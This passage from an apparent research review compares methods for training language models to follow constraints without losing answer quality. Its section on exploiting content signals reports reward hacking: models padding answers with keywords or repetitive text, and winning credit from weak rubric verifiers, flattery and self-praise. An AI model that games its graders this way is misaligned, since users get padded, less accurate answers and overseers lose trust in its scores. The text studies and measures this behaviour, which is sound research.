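$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{r(y^+)}}{e^{r(y^+)} + \sum_{i=1}^{3} e^{r(y_i^-)}}$$

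Here $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ up to a constant, so training raises the probability of the good response relative to the flawed ones. Hong and colleagues produced the flawed responses by removing half of the subjective constraints, removing all of them, or reversing their meaning. The second stage is GRPO with a format-only reward, which is the share of checkable constraints the response meets.

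Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's compliance on IFBench rose from 27.5% to 48.3%. Its score on MT-Bench, where a judge rates answers in conversations, went from 7.4 to 7.5 out of 10, and its GSM8K score went from 91.6 to 91.4. Training on all constraints together in both stages gave 45.1% compliance, so separating the constraints helped a little.

These results look better than those of any other method in this section, but MT-Bench questions lack IFBench's constraints, so the test could miss stubs that appear only when a prompt has such a constraint. Hong and colleagues also give no quality scores for a model that skipped the first stage, and they ran each experiment only once.

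Preference training beforehand is probably not enough to protect content, because the Tulu 3 model in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment had also had it and still lost 12 points on AlpacaEval. The choice of constraints may matter more. Hong and colleagues allowed only constraints that suit the task, based on what real users ask for, whereas IFTrain combines constraints with requests at random.

### How models exploit content signals

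A poorly designed content term can be as harmful as having none. Jiang and colleagues tried replacing their ordered comparison with the percentage of reference keywords that appear anywhere in the response. The model learned to include more keywords by writing very long answers. Its benchmark average was 17.8, slightly below the 18.1 it reached with no content term.

Yoon and colleagues found a similar problem when they rewarded likelihood directly:

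$$r = v + 0.1 \times e^{\ell} \quad \text{if } v > 0$$

The model learned to write the long, repetitive text described earlier, and its quality fell even further than under the constraint reward alone. Going by the average log-likelihoods, the bonus rose only from about 0.02 to 0.05, while meeting every constraint was worth 1. But GRPO magnifies such small differences when the constraint scores in a group are equal.

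Rubrics are harder to exploit, but models still learn to exploit them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (ICML, 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions. An LLM verifier decided which rubric criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Two runs used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and two used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the answers against the same criteria.

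To measure exploitation, the researchers looked at criteria that the training verifier had just begun to accept and asked how many of them all three panel members rejected:

| Verifier | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score soon levelled off. By the end of training, the panel unanimously rejected most of the newly accepted criteria. The medical model's score on HealthBench, a separate test, peaked at step 200 with the weak verifier and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but it kept improving with the strong verifier.

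Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed about the same increase in exploitation as the 7-billion-parameter model when trained on the medical questions with the weak verifier.

Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes. In 36% of the wrongly accepted cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the verifier gave credit for something the answer had not stated. In the remaining 29%, the answer addressed the right topic but not the specific point. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker verifier, made about seven times as many of these errors, but in nearly the same proportions.

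A good verifier cannot correct a rubric that leaves something out. Even after training with the strong verifier, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less factually accurate, relevant and concise, and worse overall. Most criteria tested whether an answer contained something, which rewards adding claims and does little to discourage wrong or irrelevant ones. The evidence for that explanation is correlational. If it is right, these rubrics caused roughly the opposite failure to the constraint checkers, which led models to leave out too much.

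*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that the gap between the training reward and an independent quality score widened from 29% to as much as 44% on a harder version of HealthBench. On another set of questions, the independent score fell 22 points from its peak. The paper proposes scoring each prompt on a random subset of its criteria at every step, so that the model cannot rely on one fixed template. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length among the ways models get higher scores from a judge, and builds deliberately biased verifiers to study how these behaviors develop.

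Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to decide when to stop training without consulting a panel. They put the rubric in the prompt, sampled answers from the model, and compared the log-probability of those answers with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\ell(y \mid \text{question}) - \ell(y \mid \text{question and rubric})\big]$$

The gap $\Delta$ is normally negative and approaches zero as the model learns to write, without seeing the rubric, the answers it would write if it saw the rubric. In all four runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward kept rising until the end or close to it. Stopping when $\Delta$ peaks would avoid much of the later exploitation, but it would not help with a flawed rubric, because the gap measures progress towards whatever the rubric asks for.

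### Comparing the methods

The table below shows scores before and after training with each method. It also shows scores from training on constraints alone, where the same researchers tested that.

| Method | Starting model | Compliance | Quality | Constraints alone: compliance, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty of 0.05 | Qwen3-1.7B | IFBench: 22.2 → 23.0 | Judge's rating: 3.98 → 3.98 | 41.4, 2.16 |
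| CALIF | Qwen3-1.7B | IFBench: 22.2 → 28.8 | Judge's rating: 3.98 → 4.01 | 41.4, 2.16 |
| CALIF | Average of five configurations | IFBench: 27.0 → 34.6 | Judge's rating: 4.51 → 4.59 | 44.9, 2.96 |
| Reward-model bonus | Tulu 3 8B | IFBench: 25.5 → 30 | AlpacaEval 2: 33.5 → 31.6 | 44.6, 21.3 |
| LIFT-Train | Qwen2.5 7B | IFBench: 27.0 → 27.8 | AdvancedIF: 39.2 → 40.1 | 43.0, 37.4 |
| IFDecorator | Qwen2.5 7B | IFEval: 72.6 → 83.7 | FollowBench: 52.0 → 56.1 | – |
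| STAIF | Qwen2.5 7B | IFBench: 27.5 → 48.3 | MT-Bench: 7.4 → 7.5 | – |

Most of these rows cannot be ranked against one another because the models, training data and quality measures differ. The judge rated answers to prompts with constraints, while AlpacaEval and MT-Bench use ordinary requests. AdvancedIF and FollowBench measure content and compliance together. IFDecorator's gain is on IFEval, the easier test of compliance.

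The first two rows are directly comparable because they share a model, training data and a judge. At almost the same quality, CALIF gained 6.6 points of compliance and the KL penalty gained 0.8. In separate experiments, CALIF and the reward-model bonus both started from the same Tulu 3 model and ended with about 30% compliance on IFBench. Perhaps the model can follow only about this many unfamiliar constraints while still answering properly, but two experiments are too few to tell.

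The compliance figures also overstate what these methods give up, because some of the replies that passed under the constraint reward, such as "config", were useless to the user. A fairer measure would count only responses that meet the constraints and also answer the request. AdvancedIF's overall pass rate comes close to this. Averaged over Yoon and colleagues' five configurations, it was 28.3% before training, 27.6% after training on constraints alone, and 31.8% after training with CALIF.
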